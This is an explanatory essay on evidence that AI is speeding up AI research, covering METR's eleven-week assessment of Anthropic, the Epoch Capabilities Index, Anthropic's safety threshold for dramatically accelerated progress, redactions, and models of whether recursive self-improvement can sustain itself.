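Anthropic's published survey about Opus 4.6 had only 16 respondents, so a single answer matters. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. Even if all 16 people in a random sample said that a model could not replace a researcher, up to about 17 per cent of the staff could still think that it could, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Those staff might also be the ones who used the model most skilfully.

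METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Asking survey respondents only whether AI can replace a researcher would miss such a speedup.

METR recommended a larger sample, different framing, more detailed answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating a major field of research. The dispute was therefore about whether a staff survey could support the conclusion, which will matter more when a model comes closer to the threshold.

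### Who has the ideas

Computers automatically log adoption, delegation and spending, but not discoveries, so OpenAI interviewed its researchers about where their ideas had come from. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights into pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

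This is the most direct evidence in either company's records that AI contributes to discoveries. But it is anecdotal, since the interviews covered only a sample of ideas and nobody can say how soon people would have found the same insights without AI. A change between two successive models could be the start of a trend or a difference in which ideas came up.

Anthropic found that Claude proposed better next steps than the company's researchers in 64 per cent of cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the company deliberately chose 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the proposals. Anthropic acknowledges that this was not a fair contest between people and AI, and uses the test mainly to compare successive models. Its best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time.

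Anthropic argues that AI could speed up discovery even without good judgement about what to research. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this kind of work, and Anthropic says it now takes almost no human time, "even if it still has costs in compute".

AI agents that prepare experiments faster produce more improvements only if the company has enough chips to run them. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But its computing power had also grown considerably, and OpenAI has not published how large the experiments were or how many led to an improvement.

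## Is AI already making AI progress faster?

AI is probably already making AI progress faster at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did before, and METR thinks AI's help with research is now the main reason. METR's estimate is based on the abilities of finished models, so it measures progress more directly than counts of code or staff opinions do. It does not establish whether progress will keep getting faster.

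### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the ECI draws on tests of coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing. It relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. A typical formula is

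expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−k(C − D))]

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how sharply scores rise with capability. Nobody knows C or D in advance. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The table shows the scores this formula predicts on two imaginary benchmarks, with k at 0.1.

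| Model's capability | Score on an easier benchmark (D = 120) | Score on a harder benchmark (D = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 150 | 95 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 160 | 98 per cent | 73 per cent |

The easier benchmark hardly distinguishes the two best models, but the harder one does. As long as some models have been tested on both, the method can compare an old model tested only on the easier benchmark with a new one tested only on the harder benchmark.

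A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the ECI, according to the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's data. Each point therefore corresponds to about 17 per cent more effective compute, and a straight line on the index means that effective compute is growing by a constant percentage. We can say that progress has accelerated only if the line bends upwards.

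Companies can calculate the index for models they haven't released. Anthropic's version is the AECI. OpenAI listed an "OpenAI ECI" in its November 2026 report as one measure of research output, alongside lines of code changed and experiments.

### Finding a bend in the line

Researchers test for an acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores, then two lines with different slopes, and checking whether the two lines fit much better. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an acceleration in the ECI scores of the best models across all companies, from about 8 points a year until April 2024 to about 16 a year afterwards.

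*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends measuring acceleration against a fixed baseline period, because a moving baseline can hide continuous acceleration. If progress gets 30 per cent faster every year, its pace never doubles from one year to the next, but after three years it is 2.2 times as fast as at the start.

A straight line could also be partly an artefact of benchmark design. In a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) points out that people design new benchmarks in response to new models, which might tend to produce straight lines whatever the underlying progress.

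### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

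METR's evaluators worked from Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models and dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The evaluators did not try the models themselves or ask to.

| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
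| Other ways of analysing the AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The earlier rate is for March 2024 to October 2025. The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing that assumed distribution produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Not everyone on the team shared the overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that METR could not publish.

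METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The result depends heavily on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9, and that they make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos Preview arrived, and otherwise continued at its old pace. With public models alone, one could still argue this.

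A jump and a lasting acceleration could both have happened. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and still found a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, or 1.69 times if the change starts ten weeks later. These fits were informal and used few data points, but they suggest that the acceleration is real, though METR's main figure might be somewhat too high.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

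METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about the cause. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

So far, AI has mostly contributed by helping people. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now they try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although staff saw "signs of life".

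The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If each company's progress sped up once, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

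This explanation fits the lower figure for all developers, since one company catching up would raise the overall pace by less than it raised that company's own pace. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what has kept progress fast since then. A second acceleration at OpenAI would count against nostalgebraist's account, because OpenAI has benefited from reasoning training since 2024.

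METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This finding bears directly on whether chips limit recursive self-improvement, but outsiders can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks.

### A threshold at twice the pace

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, crossing the threshold requires that overall capabilities are improving, or that Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than more compute or other inputs, is the cause.

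At this level, whether a company has reached the threshold can depend on what it compares its progress with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Anthropic as comparing progress with "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions". Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has made progress only 1.67 times as fast. The company would be at the threshold if it compared its current pace with its past pace, but below it if it compared its current pace with what it would be without AI.

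Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Benzinga (2026), it had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from one of the indicators in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

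No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the result sound clearer than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic already has.

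### What outsiders can check

METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts, and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because a competitor could use a list of what speeds up research, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that outsiders most need.

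METR could at least state where a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which conclusions depend on trust. They can partly test the benchmark analysis by redrawing the graph, as dprkay did, but they have no way to test the figure of 80 per cent.

Access also depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also discloses that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

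### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled researchers' output. Cotra uses three steps to estimate the increase in output at very roughly tenfold.

The first step is to separate software from hardware. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration in effective compute. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, algorithms must now improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times, partly because AI may not be responsible for all of the speed-up.

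The second step accounts for experimental compute, which AI help does not increase. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and that σ is 1. Labour then has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. The result is sensitive to the weight given to compute.

| Weight of experimental compute | Labour needed for software to improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
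|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 2.8 times | 4.0 times | 5.2 times |
| One-half | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| Two-thirds | 8 times | 16 times | 27 times |

If compute is harder to replace, the increase in labour must be larger. With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, a software speed-up of 2.5 takes 11 times the labour. With a σ of 0.5, that speed-up is impossible, because even unlimited labour could only double the pace. So if METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, the acceleration is evidence against the most severe versions of the compute bottleneck. It is little evidence for or against milder versions, which would take effect only at much higher ratios of labour to compute.

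The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate, which was between four and nine, to about ten, and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

We can check this step with Jones's equation. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, labour and compute have equal weights, and efficiency used to triple every year. If software has been improving twice as fast for five months, researchers now need ten times the labour they would have had without AI, which matches Cotra's figure. But if it has been improving 2.5 times as fast for a whole year, they need about 170 times as much. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything close to that. Either the difficulty of finding new ideas is growing more slowly than we assumed, or AI has driven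 the acceleration for only part of the year, as METR also believes.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The agreement is weak support because the staff figure comes from emoji reactions in informal polls. Cotra also means a demanding kind of uplift, in which each researcher does everything ten times as fast.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

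In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, meaning that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. The third quantity, the response of research effort to capability, must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

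Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual response, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave no uplift at the start of this period and, at the end, the fourfold uplift that staff had reported for Mythos Preview. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point added about 9 per cent to the uplift. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop looked too weak to sustain an acceleration.

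| Uplift over the 16 points | Gain per point if uplift raises research effort one for one | Gain per point if labour has half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 4 times | 9 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 10 times | 15 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 12 times | 17 per cent | 8 per cent |

A 10- to 12-fold uplift seems to bring the loop to the threshold, but only in the more generous column. The October polls were also about a more capable model than Opus 4.8. If that model scored ten points higher, the twelvefold uplift came from 26 points instead of 16, and each point added 10 per cent to the uplift. The later evidence therefore puts the estimate closer to the threshold than before, but still below it.

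An average over the whole period could hide a recent rise. If the entire fourfold uplift had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has probably been increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

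The return to research matters just as much. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, as Anson Ho estimates, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. If the return is only 0.6, the threshold rises to 26 per cent. Because these inputs are so uncertain, the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether the loop already sustains itself.

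### Diminishing returns and losses in the loop

Sceptics can accept that AI has sped up research and still doubt that the speed-up will build on itself. Ramez Naam made the case for diminishing returns in September 2026. Under the same assumptions as before, AI's uplift would have to grow ninefold over another year just to keep software progress at twice its old pace. If the uplift stopped growing, progress would drift back towards its old rate as the remaining ideas got harder to find.

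Each additional point in a model's score takes 17 per cent more effective compute than the last. Agents also seem to quickly run out of improvements they can make, as they did on the NanoGPT speedrun. Naam found a gap between horizons extrapolated from tests and those inside OpenAI and Google, which suggests that a rising benchmark score may overstate the gain in useful research.

Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) emphasises the losses in each cycle of self-improvement. A better algorithm may not make the model much better at research, a better researcher may still have to wait for chips, and some of the extra experiments will find nothing. These losses multiply, so if the return to research is 1.4 and each gain passes through four steps that each keep 80 per cent of what reaches them, the strength of the whole loop is 1.4 × 0.8^4, or about 0.57. Each improvement then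 leads to a smaller one, even though no single step is a serious bottleneck.

Progress could also accelerate in some skills but not in others. Both the AECI and METR's conclusion concern well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train for. Cunningham and colleagues model uneven progress by adding a term for how much more or less broader skills benefit from better algorithms as the algorithms improve. For example, if the feedback loops have a combined strength of 1.2, algorithmic progress accelerates. But if each 1 per cent gain in efficiency also makes broader skills 0.3 per cent less responsive to further gains, the total for those skills is 0.9, and their growth slows down.

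The main reply is that the speed-up so far has been larger than most people expected. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, the losses Lambert describes did not prevent a doubling within months of the essay. METR also saw no strong diminishing returns in Anthropic's data.

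Diminishing returns do not rule out acceleration either, because the uplift may grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Staff estimates of the uplift rose from about 4x in March to about 12x in October. If that rate continued for a year, the uplift would grow six- to sevenfold, not far short of the ninefold growth needed. If λ is 1 and β is only 0.5, threefold growth would be enough. But the two polls used different methods, so this growth rate is little better than a guess.

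The replies are more convincing against the claim that AI cannot speed up research much than against the claim that the speed-up will level off. AI could still have doubled the pace of research, despite all the losses and diminishing returns the sceptics describe, if its first contributions were large enough.

### Faster, or faster and faster?

METR's main analysis uses two straight lines, one rising roughly 15 points a year before October 2025 and the other about 29 points a year after it. If the second line stays straight, Anthropic has had a very large but one-off speed-up. Self-sustaining acceleration would make the line keep bending upwards even without faster growth in chips or staff.

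dprkay suspects that it may already be bending, with progress about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and twice as fast only recently. Successive estimates have indeed risen, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 to 1.9 in METR's assessment. But they cover different sets of models, so some of the rise comes from adding internal ones.

Even with more data, an acceleration would take time to detect. Suppose the slope rises steadily from 29 points a year to 43.5 over the next twelve months. After six months, the best model would be less than 2 points above the straight-line trend, which is about the difference dprkay found between an early version of an Anthropic model and the released version. After a year, the gap would be about 7 points, which should be easier to detect if the benchmarks can still measure models that strong.
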